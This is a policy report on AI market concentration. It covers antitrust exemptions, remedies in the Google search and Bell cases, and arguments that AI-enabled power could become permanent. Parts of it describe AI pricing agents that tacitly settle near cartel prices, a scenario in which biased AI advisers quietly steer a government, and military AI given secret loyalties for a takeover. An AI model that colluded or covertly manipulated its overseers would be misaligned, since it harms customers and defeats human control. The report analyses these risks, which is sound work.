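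Critics suspect the companies want relief from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", though they also propose a structure for safety talks. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, argues that the American giants would love to stop competing with each other and be protected from Chinese rivals. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson has also doubted the companies' sincerity, because they are asking for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time.

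The commercial benefit of a joint slowdown could be large. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, a model that would normally lose 92 percent of its share in a year would lose only 71 percent if an agreement halved how fast the alternatives improve. Each company could then earn more from every model and would need to train new ones less often.

If only the leading AI companies agreed to slow down, developers of open-weight models, who are only months behind, would keep improving and might catch up. The agreement would reduce concentration, and the companies that signed it would have a strong reason to want the same limits for everyone else. Competition is most at risk when the leaders write limits that the government then imposes on entrants.

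The scope of an exemption therefore matters more than the companies' motives. An exemption for sharing safety tests would mostly preserve competition to release better models. An exemption for agreements on the pace of development would directly restrain that competition. It would be easier to defend if public officials set the limits, the terms were public, discussion of prices and customers remained illegal, and the permission expired after a year or two. Even then, officials would have to judge whether the reduction in risk justified the slower progress.

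### Proposals for stronger brakes

The existing rules mostly act on mergers or on a few designated platforms. Several proposals would go further and limit how a company can use a strong position in one layer of the supply chain:

| Brake | What it might require | Advantage it would weaken | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access duty | A cloud company rents chips to rival developers on the same terms as to its own | Control of scarce computing power | Owners build fewer data centres |
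| Interoperability | A personal agent's history and permissions can move to a rival's agent | Customer lock-in | Leaks of private data |
| Separation of layers | A cloud or chip company may not own a model developer | Favouring one's own products | Loss of savings from joint design |
| Utility-style regulation | A regulator controls prices and requires equal treatment | Monopoly pricing | Regulators misjudge costs and slow new products |

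In *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) worry most about competition among applications built on AI models. A company that sells both a model and a medical app, for example, could charge rival apps more for the model or give them slower service. They argue that control of the infrastructure will decide whether oligopolists or entrepreneurs build the next applications. Bologa quotes a similar concern from Gail Slater, formerly the Justice Department's chief antitrust official, about cloud providers that favour their own AI through prices, bundling or access to computing power.

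In *After the AI Crash* (2026), Asad Ramzanali proposes a new regulatory agency, utility-style rules and a "Glass-Steagall for AI". The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated American commercial banks from investment banks. By analogy, an AI version would separate some layers of the industry.

The argument for regulating AI as a utility is that it may be a natural monopoly, meaning one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two. With the same illustrative costs as before, 300 million dollars for training and 10 dollars per customer, one company can serve 20 million customers for 500 million dollars. Two companies with 10 million customers each would spend a total of 800 million, because both have to train a model. Where competition wastes this much money, governments have often accepted a monopoly and controlled its prices, as they did with railways.

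In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) object that the second company does not have to pay 300 million dollars, because it can wait six months and train an equally good model for a fraction of the cost. If that fraction were a tenth, two companies could serve the market for 530 million dollars, only 6 percent more than one company would spend. Goldstein and Salib expect such fast-following to continue indefinitely, because the last increment of quality takes a very large amount of compute and algorithms keep getting more efficient.

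The cost of imitation matters a great deal here. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, six months of progress cuts a cost of 300 million dollars to about 170 million. Cutting it to 30 million, a tenth of the original, would take something more, such as cheaper chips, distillation from the leader's model or accepting slightly lower quality. The short lag of open-weight models supports Goldstein and Salib on the speed of imitation. The evidence on its cost is weaker because published training costs often leave out failed experiments.

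They also reject the comparison with social networks. They argue that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises hard problems and learns from the correct answers, so success depends more on well-designed practice environments than on data from millions of users. This weakens the loop from users to better models, but it does less to weaken the loop from revenue to better models, because a rich company can pay for more environments and more computing power to run them.

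Their last objection is that some temporary market power may be needed to pay for research, because a company that expects competitors to copy its model immediately has little reason to spend billions on it. They conclude that doing nothing may be the best policy for now, and consider controls on price and quality especially harmful. But they deliberately cover only general-purpose models, not chips, cloud services or ownership across layers, so their objections are stronger against price controls on chatbots than against separating cloud companies from developers.

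AEI's *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* defends large firms more broadly. It cites studies finding that mergers in industries such as hard drives and cloud computing often coincided with more research spending, and that technology bought by the largest companies became more widely used and cited. Start-ups may also innovate more if they hope a large company will buy them. These are good reasons not to forbid every acquisition. But companies that merge may have been planning more research anyway, and a technology can spread to many users while control passes to fewer owners.

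Access duties and separation would probably discourage investment least where a company already has spare capacity or where joint ownership saves little. They could strongly discourage a company from building a planned data centre, because it would bear the losses if the centre failed and have to share it if it succeeded. A duty to pay the owner a fair return would reduce that problem, but costs would again have to be measured, which is difficult.

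### If the market crashes

Most of these rules are based on the assumption that the danger comes from growth. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, instead warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a collapse like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

In Tech Policy Press' interview *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, Ramzanali calls a crash plausible but not certain. The reason he gave in March 2026 is that companies are investing trillions of dollars based on revenues in the tens of billions. Developers that depend on investors would run out of money first. The largest cloud companies have other profitable businesses, and AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that their wealth lets them bear short-term losses and still gain in the long run.

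Railways are a discouraging precedent. According to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, the industry consolidated after the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American track. J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganised many of the bankrupt lines.

Merger control is weakest when a developer is about to fail, because American officials may then accept a purchase they would otherwise oppose if there is no other reasonable buyer. The choice of buyer still affects concentration. Suppose, using Du's figures, that a developer with 10 percent of the market goes bankrupt. If its customers spread among the survivors in proportion to their size, the index rises from 2,086 to about 2,450. If OpenAI buys it and keeps all its customers, the index rises to 2,766. If a newcomer buys it, the index does not rise.

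Ramzanali proposes that Congress turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and continue research that companies stop funding. Smaller developers could then rent computing power from an owner that does not compete with them. Open-weight models would also survive their makers' bankruptcy, since anyone who had downloaded them could keep using them, but someone would still have to pay for their successors. Before the crash, a government would need to have the money, legal authority and staff to run the data centres, because creditors can sell chips within weeks and a new agency takes much longer to set up.

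## Experiments and past cases of weakening a dominant firm

Regulators have barely begun to use brakes on AI developers, so most of the evidence on how well such brakes work comes from older industries. Economists have paid people to try a rival to Google's search engine. They have also studied what American inventors did after the authorities made the country's telephone monopoly license its patents, and after they later broke it up.

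### Paying people to leave Google

Google handles about 90 percent of the world's web searches, although changing search engine is free and takes a few clicks. To find out why so few people do it, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran a two-month experiment with American desktop users in spring 2024. A browser extension recorded which search engine the participants used. Of the 1,461 people in the final sample, 96 percent began as Google users. Apart from a small control group, these Google users received one of three treatments at random:

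- Some had to choose a default search engine, with instructions for changing it. Only 1.2 percent chose to switch to Microsoft's Bing.
- Some could earn a bonus by using Bing for two weeks, after which they made the same free choice. For $10, 58 percent switched, and a third of those kept Bing after the payments ended.
- Some could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, and then received no further instructions. Four-fifths accepted. Bing still had 60 percent of their searches after two weeks and 46 percent after two months.

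The two-day treatment kept more people on Bing than the two-week treatment, partly because nobody asked them to choose again. Of those who stayed and answered a later survey, 42 percent had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38 percent preferred Bing. Of those who kept Bing after the two-week treatment, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that the effort of switching search engines hardly matters, but that 34 percent of users never reconsider their default. Many others underrate Bing because they have never tried it. A company can therefore keep its customers even when they could easily leave. This counts against Hovenkamp's advice that courts should be slower to infer market power where switching is easy.

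### What different remedies would do

The researchers used these results to simulate several remedies in the American desktop market, counting only Google and Bing:

| Policy | Google's share | Gain or loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | – |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| A choice screen when people install Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
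| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |

The choice screen does little because most Google users choose Google when asked. Allcott and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the choice screen on European Android phones also had only a small effect.

Making Bing the default everywhere would shift the most searches, but mostly through people's inattention. If all Chrome users knew both search engines well and chose freely, 18 percent would choose Bing. With Bing as the default, its share on Chrome would be 46 percent: the 34 percent who never reconsider the default, plus 18 percent of everyone else. Most of those 34 percent would prefer Google, so about 28 percent of Chrome users would end up with a search engine they like less.

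A temporary default avoids most of this harm, because people try Bing and then have to choose. Google would still keep nearly three-quarters of the market. The HHI would fall from about 8,030 to 6,160, more than three times the level at which American merger officials consider a market highly concentrated. Google leads partly because most people prefer it.

The participants were paid survey-takers who were younger and better educated than the average American. The experiment left out phones, where switching may be harder. The simulations assume that Google would not respond to a remedy, for example by redesigning its pages. Microsoft supplied the Bing data. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had been a litigation consultant for Google.

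### The feedback from data

Some regulators suspect that Google's lead in search reinforces itself, because more searches give it more data, which improves its results and attracts more searches. An AI developer could benefit from a similar loop. Search is one of the few markets where researchers have tried to measure the effect.

The loop has two links. For the first, Allcott and colleagues used Bing's own records to estimate how much additional data improves its results. If Bing had Google's data, the proportion of searches in which people click on the top result would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. For the second, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants. They rated Bing lower afterwards, but its share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. (A loss of up to 9 points would also fit the data.)

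Because both links are weak, the loop would strengthen the effect of most policies on market shares by only about 1 percent. Allcott and colleagues note that a strong enough loop could tip the market towards either company, but the one they measured is far too weak to do so. Their analysis is among the best available evidence on whether user data can produce a tipping point, though they call this part of it speculative. It covers only search and click data and leaves out other advantages of size, such as spreading the cost of indexing the web over more users.

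The result also concerns a rival that already has a lot of data. A newcomer would gain more, because each doubling of the data helps by roughly the same amount. On the same estimates, a search engine as good as Bing but with no click data would start at about 18 percent, and Google's data would help that engine about five times as much as it would help Bing.

The second link, from a better product to more customers, may be much stronger for AI models. Customers on OpenRouter respond strongly to small differences in capability, so a model that improved even slightly with extra data could win many more customers, at least among software developers.

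### The Google search case

Google already had about 80 percent of American searches in 2009, but the US Justice Department did not sue until October 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, largely through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google spends about $26 billion a year on default placement. The court decided on remedies in September 2025, almost five years after the lawsuit began.

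Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, but let it keep paying Apple and others for default placement.

Generative AI was an important reason for this restraint. Mehta wrote that it had changed the course of the case, because AI companies had the money and technology to challenge Google as no traditional search engine had for many years. The ban on exclusive contracts also covers Google's Gemini assistant, to keep Google from doing in AI what it had done in search.

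This reasoning makes the remedy depend on a forecast. If people increasingly ask chatbots instead of searching, forcing Google to sell Chrome would have done a lot of damage for little benefit. But even with a ban on exclusive contracts, Google could use Chrome to introduce people to Gemini before they try any other assistant, and the experiment with Bing suggests that first exposure matters a great deal.

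*The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) argues that the remedies do not match the severity of the offences. In a separate case about advertising tools, Judge Leonie Brinkema also found that Google had broken the law, but she declined to break up the company in an order released in September 2026. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

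Both sides have appealed in the search case. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants to keep the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The states that joined the lawsuit warn that Google will otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct," according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

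Google wants the appeals court to overturn the finding altogether, and argues that it won by competing on the merits (its brief is quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. They also disagree about what the existing order requires, and Google complains that enforcers are demanding measures the court never imagined (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

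The appeal concerns a ban on Google paying for defaults, which is probably the remedy that would matter most. Allcott and colleagues estimate that such a ban could cut Google's market share by up to 39 percentage points if Bing bought the defaults instead, while data sharing would not change Google's share. The ban could also make many users worse off. Data sharing might achieve more than estimated if AI companies with little search data of their own used the shared data to build new products.

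### Free access to Bell's patents

The American telephone monopoly is a longer-running case, and its effects are easier to measure. The Bell System ran most of the country's telephones and made equipment for them. In 1949 the government sued it for shutting rival manufacturers out of the equipment market. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. The decree left Bell intact but required it to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones.

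*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared inventions that built on Bell's patents with inventions that built on closely matched patents from other companies, which the decree did not affect. It found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. An earlier version of the paper (2017) put the increase in inventions building on Bell's patents at 17 percent and attributed it mainly to young and small companies.

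Free patents probably did little for telephone equipment because Bell still ran the network and bought most of its equipment from its own subsidiary. A newcomer could have used Bell's technology to make a better switchboard but would have had few customers for it. The same could happen if a court made a cloud company license its AI models but left it in control of the chips and the largest customers. Access to the technology may help most in markets the dominant company does not control.

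The decree also kept Bell out of most other businesses. Some of the new inventions outside telecommunications may therefore have come from companies that no longer feared Bell as a competitor, and free patents alone may not have produced them.

### The break-up of 1984

A second lawsuit, begun in 1974, ended in the break-up of the Bell System ten years later. Its parent company, AT&T, kept the long-distance network and the equipment business, while seven independent regional companies took over local telephone services. The regional companies no longer had the same reason to buy AT&T's equipment, so rival manufacturers gained customers they had not gained under the 1956 decree.

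*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that American inventors' telecommunications patents increased by 19 percent in total after the breakup. Companies unrelated to Bell accounted for the increase. Bell's successors patented less than before, but produced no fewer of the most important inventions.

This is evidence against the fear that breaking up a company with an excellent research laboratory must slow technical progress, but weaker evidence that break-ups generally help. Patent counts measure how much people invent, but are a poor guide to prices, service or the cost of dividing a company. ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) notes that few empirical studies of break-ups exist and that the costs can be enormous. It argues that authorities should use a break-up only if the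 benefits are substantial and no cheaper remedy would achieve them.

The industry also became more concentrated again. By the end of 2006, one of the seven regional companies had bought three of the others and AT&T itself. This did not restore the old monopoly, because mobile phones and cable companies had brought new competition by then. But the mergers show that a break-up needs merger control afterwards to keep the companies separate.

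### When AI models set the prices

Breaking up a dominant AI developer would give other businesses more suppliers of AI models. This might also make those businesses' own markets more competitive, since sellers that use different models should find it harder to coordinate prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this idea in a simulated market with four sellers.

An AI agent set each seller's price. The agents ran on the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating or undercutting. The agents could not communicate, but in each of 200 rounds they saw everyone's recent prices. Lee tried 11 combinations of models and ran each 20 times.

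Each unit cost 1 to make. Under full competition, the price would be 1.33 and each seller would earn 0.08 per round. A cartel would charge 2.05, and each seller would earn 0.20. But if one member of the cartel cut its price to 1.50, it would earn 0.34 while the others fell to 0.08, so a high price lasts only if the sellers resist this temptation. The table shows how far average profit rose from the competitive level (0 percent) towards the cartel level (100 percent):

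| Models in the market | Gain in profit | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini only | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT only | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
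| All four | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The figure for GPT is negative because its agents' prices usually drifted so far above the cartel price that many customers stopped buying, not because the agents competed hard. These high prices hurt both customers and sellers.

The outcome depended mostly on where prices started and when they stopped falling. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models largely stopped reacting. When a rival newly undercut them after that, they lowered their price in the next round only about a fifth of the time. Markets with Gemini therefore tended to settle at a high price. DeepSeek cut prices more aggressively in the early rounds, so when it met Claude, which started lower, the price usually settled nearer the competitive level. GPT kept making small changes, and two GPT sellers were enough to keep most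 markets from settling.

These results give only limited support to the idea that a variety of suppliers protects competition. Every market had four sellers, so the HHI would be about 2,500 whenever their prices were similar, yet profits ranged from near-competitive to near-cartel levels. Adding Gemini to a Claude market made it less competitive, while adding DeepSeek made it more competitive. Across all combinations, mixed markets were not significantly more competitive than markets with a single model. The market with all four models was significantly more competitive, but that result only just passes a strict statistical test. A competition authority would need to know how particular models behave together as well as how many there are.

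An investigator who looked for the seller with the largest profit could also blame the wrong company. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini kept the price up, while DeepSeek charged slightly less and earned more. The investigator would therefore pick DeepSeek, which had only followed Gemini's pricing.

Lee used one set of instructions and only the cheapest models, and expects the ranking of models to change as developers release new ones. Some evidence from real markets also suggests that pricing software can weaken competition. Lee cites research on German petrol stations, which found that in local markets with two stations, profit margins rose after both adopted such software, but not when only one did.

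### Applying these cases to AI developers

An owner can share patents or search data and still have all of them. Computing power is different, because a chip that is training a rival's model cannot train the owner's at the same time. So neither the Bell decree nor the Google case shows how a duty to share data centres would affect investment. The closest precedents are probably other facilities with limited capacity, such as railway lines and pipelines.

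Bell's patents also stayed useful for years, whereas a frontier AI model loses most of its revenue share within a year. An order to license only a leader's existing models would therefore soon be worth little. Including future models would keep the order useful for longer, but it would give the leader less reason to build them.

The lawsuits were also slow, taking seven years to produce a remedy in 1956, ten in 1984 and almost five in the Google case. A lead in AI models currently halves in 12 to 17 months, so rivals would usually catch up before a court could act. Slow courts matter more for chips and cloud computing, where firms keep their leads longer. They would also matter if leads began to grow by themselves, as many do in RAND's simulations.

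Rules about defaults could take effect sooner, and personal agents are an obvious place to test them. Researchers could repeat the search experiment by paying people to use a different company's agent for two weeks and counting how many went back. Switching would probably be harder than it is in search. If people who tried another agent often kept it, a temporary default or a free trial might be enough to weaken the leader. If nearly everyone went back, regulators would need to find out whether the first agent was better or just had more data about its users. If the difference was the data, that would be a reason to make personal data portable.

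Telephones and search engines contributed little to the design of their successors. Companies that received Bell's patents could catch up with technology that changed at the pace of human research. If a leading AI model greatly accelerated its owner's research, rivals with a licence for that model might still fall behind, because the owner would already be using the next one.

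## Arguments that concentrated capability could become permanent

Court cases and market data can show how hard a lead is to undo over years or decades. Some writers argue that a lead in AI could last for centuries or far longer. Nobody can observe that, so they reason about what advanced AI would allow its owners to do. Put together, their argument has four steps:

1. A lead in AI becomes economic and political power.
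2. AI replaces the workers, officials and soldiers whose cooperation rulers have always needed.
3. Whoever controls the AI uses it to prevent any challenge.
4. The arrangement outlives its founders.

The argument depends on all four steps. If each step had an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had, the whole argument would have a 41 percent chance of holding. At 50 percent each, the chance would be only 6 percent. A government already has political power, so the argument requires fewer steps for a state than for a company.

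Writers also disagree about how long an arrangement must last to be a grave concern. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic means of regaining it. This standard is hard to meet. A regime with a 5 percent chance of falling each year has even odds of lasting about 14 years, and one with a 0.1 percent chance about 700 years. A regime would have even odds of lasting a million years only if its yearly chance of falling averaged less than one in 1.4 million.

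MacAskill and Moorhouse use a less strict standard in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They would count a stable worldwide dictatorship as one of humanity's gravest challenges even if a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely. A 700-year regime would easily meet that standard without being permanent in the stricter sense.

### From a lead in AI to political power

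MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. In such a period, a constant head start could become much more valuable. They give a toy example in which the size of an economy at time t is e^(t²), so that its growth keeps accelerating. Group A follows the same path as group B but is one unit of time ahead. A's economy is then larger by a factor of

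e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

At t = 1, A is about 20 times as large as B, and at t = 2 about 150 times. Under ordinary exponential growth, e^t, the same one-unit head start would keep A 2.7 times as large indefinitely. In both cases B stays one unit of time behind, and A does nothing to hold it back. The ratio between them rises only while growth keeps accelerating. If both economies reached the same ceiling, B would get there one unit of time after A, and the two would then be the same size.

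To stay ahead, a leader would therefore have to turn its temporary lead into a lasting advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could buy up rare minerals and the best sites for power generation, build solar farms on the high seas or in space, file patents on an unprecedented scale, or shape regulation in its own favour. Ownership of such assets could outlast a technical lead, but it would be only as secure as the laws or weapons protecting it.

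*Extreme power concentration*, an article by Hadshar for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how power could pass to a few people without a coup. In its invented scenario, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, a few months ahead of its competitors. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under one council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, but the AI advisers, which are subtly biased towards Apex, predict economic collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly but no longer need to.

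Much of this resembles existing lobbying and officials' existing reliance on companies for expertise. The scenario's weakest assumption is that the biased advice goes unnoticed for years because other people's models are too primitive to detect it. That would require a much larger capability gap than the few months that now separate the best open-weight models from the best public closed ones, although such a gap could exist if Apex kept its best models to itself.

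A company or country might also outgrow everyone else. According to 80,000 Hours, no company today earns as much as 1 percent of world output. One that started at 1 percent and grew 33 percent a year, while the rest of the world grew 3 percent, would reach half of world output in about 18 years and 99 percent in about 36. As its customers' share of the world economy shrank, more of its growth would have to come from its own machines. It would also need governments not to intervene for more than three decades.

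Governments have so far intervened in AI companies' affairs, and the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that a state can still overrule a leading developer. There is fairly good evidence that a lead in AI produces income, especially for chips, but much weaker evidence that income gives a company control over a government. The first step is therefore more plausible for a state that takes over its AI companies, or governs jointly with them, than for a company acting alone.

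### Workers, officials and soldiers

A dictator needs people to collect taxes, run ministries and put down revolts, and those people can refuse or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a dictator could rule with far fewer supporters if obedient AI systems did this work. 80,000 Hours makes the same point about large projects. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million, all of whom have to find the work at least acceptable. A company that used AI instead would need to persuade very few people.

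Governments also have a financial reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and educated people pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies paid nearly all the taxes, that reason would weaken. Elections would remain, but 80,000 Hours warns that rapid change could make them too infrequent to matter much. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a four-year term would span 40 years of progress at today's pace.

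People's bargaining power depends more on which tasks still need them than on how much work is automated overall. If AI did 95 percent of the work in an economy but technicians still had to repair the data centres, a strike by those technicians could stop almost everything. Growiec and colleagues' distinction between AI that needs people and AI that can do every essential task therefore matters for politics as well as wages, because strikes would lose all their force only in the second case.

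Automating soldiers would probably matter sooner than automating the whole economy. 80,000 Hours describes three ways in which someone could use military AI to seize a country:

- A head of state could have the systems trained to obey one person instead of the law.
- Developers could give them a secret loyalty, which they might pass on to the models they help to build.
- An attacker could hack many of them at once.

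Small forces have taken power before, sometimes with only a few battalions, by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. But coups in mature democracies are extremely rare, and no one has tried one with an automated army. The argument that AI would remove the need for soldiers' consent is sound for an army with no human soldiers. It is a political question whether any country would build such an army without giving courts, legislators or rival commanders some control over it, and 80,000 Hours itself expects militaries to be cautious unless competition or war hurries them.

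### Local knowledge and central control

Economists have long had another reason to doubt that one organisation could run everything. In 1945, Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner could not direct an economy efficiently, because much of the necessary knowledge is held by people on the spot and cannot reach the centre in time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this objection because it can turn local know-how into easily transmitted data and process far more of that data than a human manager can.

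Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. If a manager owns her café, she has a strong reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she keeps the benefit even if she falls out with headquarters. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them. As long as the local knowledge stays in the managers' heads, the model always favours local ownership. Once the knowledge can move, central ownership is better whenever

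λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort, and α is the fraction of the uncoordinated return that she could get without headquarters. If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the return by more than 60 percent. If a manager can achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. (Central ownership may also be better when the condition fails, since it is sufficient but not necessary.)

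The other obstacle is the amount of information that headquarters can handle. With N managers and a headquarters that can process information about K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is again 0.2. A headquarters that can process information about 50 of them needs a λ above 2.4. If AI lets it handle all 100, a λ above 1.2 is enough.

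Retailers provide some evidence that information technology can move decisions to headquarters. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used central software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research finding that single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. But these examples predate today's AI, and the chains still compete with one another.

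This matters for permanence because centrally run economies have often performed worse than their rivals. If AI removed that disadvantage, a centralised regime would have one less reason to fail. However, the model does not show how anyone could seize power, because the parties choose the owner together, for their joint benefit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also assume that the managers cannot cooperate without headquarters. If AI made it easy for independent cafés to coordinate directly, they could get some of the same gains without giving up ownership.

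Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several conditions that would still favour local decisions. People may remain better at handling rare cases, reading faces or judging unusual tastes. Some decisions have to happen faster than a signal can travel to the centre and back, and no contract, even one between machines, can anticipate every situation. Local control may also do better in turbulent times, when it matters more to react quickly to new information. If headquarters' own knowledge becomes easy to transfer, local managers can use it too. Merger control, data-portability rules and professional licensing can keep decisions dispersed even where centralisation would be more efficient, and people may want a human judge or doctor.

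They expect these exceptions to cover less and less of the economy as AI improves. That seems reasonable for the technical exceptions, but legal limits can hold however good AI becomes. They can last only until someone has enough power to repeal them, so they are a way to prevent a concentrated regime but offer little protection once it exists.

### Preventing a challenge

People who want to resist a regime have to find one another, agree on what is wrong and act before the regime stops them. AI could make all three harder. Governments already use it to watch people through cameras, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect better surveillance and lie detection to help authoritarian governments identify dissenters in vast amounts of data. 80,000 Hours adds that companies and officials could hide what their best systems do, and that people might come to rely on AI advisers that favour the companies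 that built them. A company's training methods could produce this bias by accident.

Faster technological progress could also protect whoever is ahead. The American lawsuit over Google's search monopoly took almost five years to produce a remedy. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a case that long would span about half a century of progress at today's rate. AI could help courts and legislators work faster, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human thinking and fixed institutional schedules to remain bottlenecks.

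The same tools could help the opposition. Surveillance can expose officials who are plotting a coup, and 80,000 Hours notes that AI could make governments more transparent or direct democracy more practical. Who benefits depends largely on who has access to good models and to information about the government. Citizens who can run models nearly as capable as the state's can check official claims and organise easily, but if only the state has such models, its advantage grows with each improvement. This step of the argument therefore depends on capability already being extremely concentrated, so it is weak evidence that moderate concentration would become extreme.

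A regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies to help its opponents by broadcasting information, sheltering exiles or arming a resistance, as other states could if it controlled only a single country.

### Outliving the founders

Dictators die, and their successors often change course. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution based on AGI could avoid this and pursue the same goals for millions of years or more.

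The founders would begin by storing their goals in much more detail than a constitution allows. The record could be a trained AI model or, if the technology existed, a digital emulation of a human mind. An institution can keep a digital record from degrading by storing several copies in different places, comparing them regularly and correcting any differences. If each bit in a copy has a one in a thousand chance of flipping between checks, a majority vote among three copies reduces the chance of storing the wrong value to about three in a million. With nine copies, the chance is about one in eight trillion.

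AI systems would then carry out and enforce the goals. They would not age, and the institution could make as many as it needed. If one began to drift from those goals, the institution could replace it with a fresh copy of the original. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a regime that continually replaces its whole AI workforce in this way. To settle a new question, the institution could start up an unaltered copy of the stored mind and ask it what the founders would have wanted.

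This would work only if developers can build AGI and make it reliably pursue the goals they give it, and if the institution has enough power to defeat any outside threat. It could get that power if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it. Finnveden and colleagues mainly argue that such an institution is feasible, and do not claim that anyone is likely to build one.

Engineers already know how to copy and correct data, so that part of the argument is strong. Reliable loyalty is much less certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse say there is no widely accepted solution to the problem of aligning and controlling advanced AI. Error correction also protects the stored goals only from independent damage, not from an administrator who can change all nine copies or the program that compares them.

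An institution could also struggle to interpret its founder's instructions. A founder who told it in 2030 to "protect the nation" might have no opinion about what that means a thousand years later, if most citizens then live in space or exist as software. The institution could consult an untouched copy of the founder's mind, but the copy would first have to learn about the new world, which could change its views. The institution could erase the copy afterwards, but it would still have to decide how much to tell the next one. Goals that are simple and easy to check, such as keeping one family in office, would probably survive better than a complicated ideology.

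Lasting arrangements can arise without a dictator. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could restrict their automated armies through a treaty enforced by AI systems, and that the treaty could stay in force even after both countries regretted it. Parents might use future neuroscience to make their children's religious beliefs unchangeable. In both cases, the decision would be hard to reverse even if power were quite dispersed.

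### Imitation, coalitions and failure from within

The most immediate objection to permanence is that rivals imitate the leader. A developer's lead in AI models now halves in 12 to 17 months, and 80,000 Hours accepts that AI research may turn out to reinforce itself only weakly, in which case no developer could keep a large lead. Defenders of the argument reply that a short lead may be enough if progress speeds up. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a three-month lead would be equivalent to two and a half years at today's pace. The leader would still have to do something irreversible in those three months, such as disabling its rivals' data centres or armies, or its lead would be no more permanent than today's.

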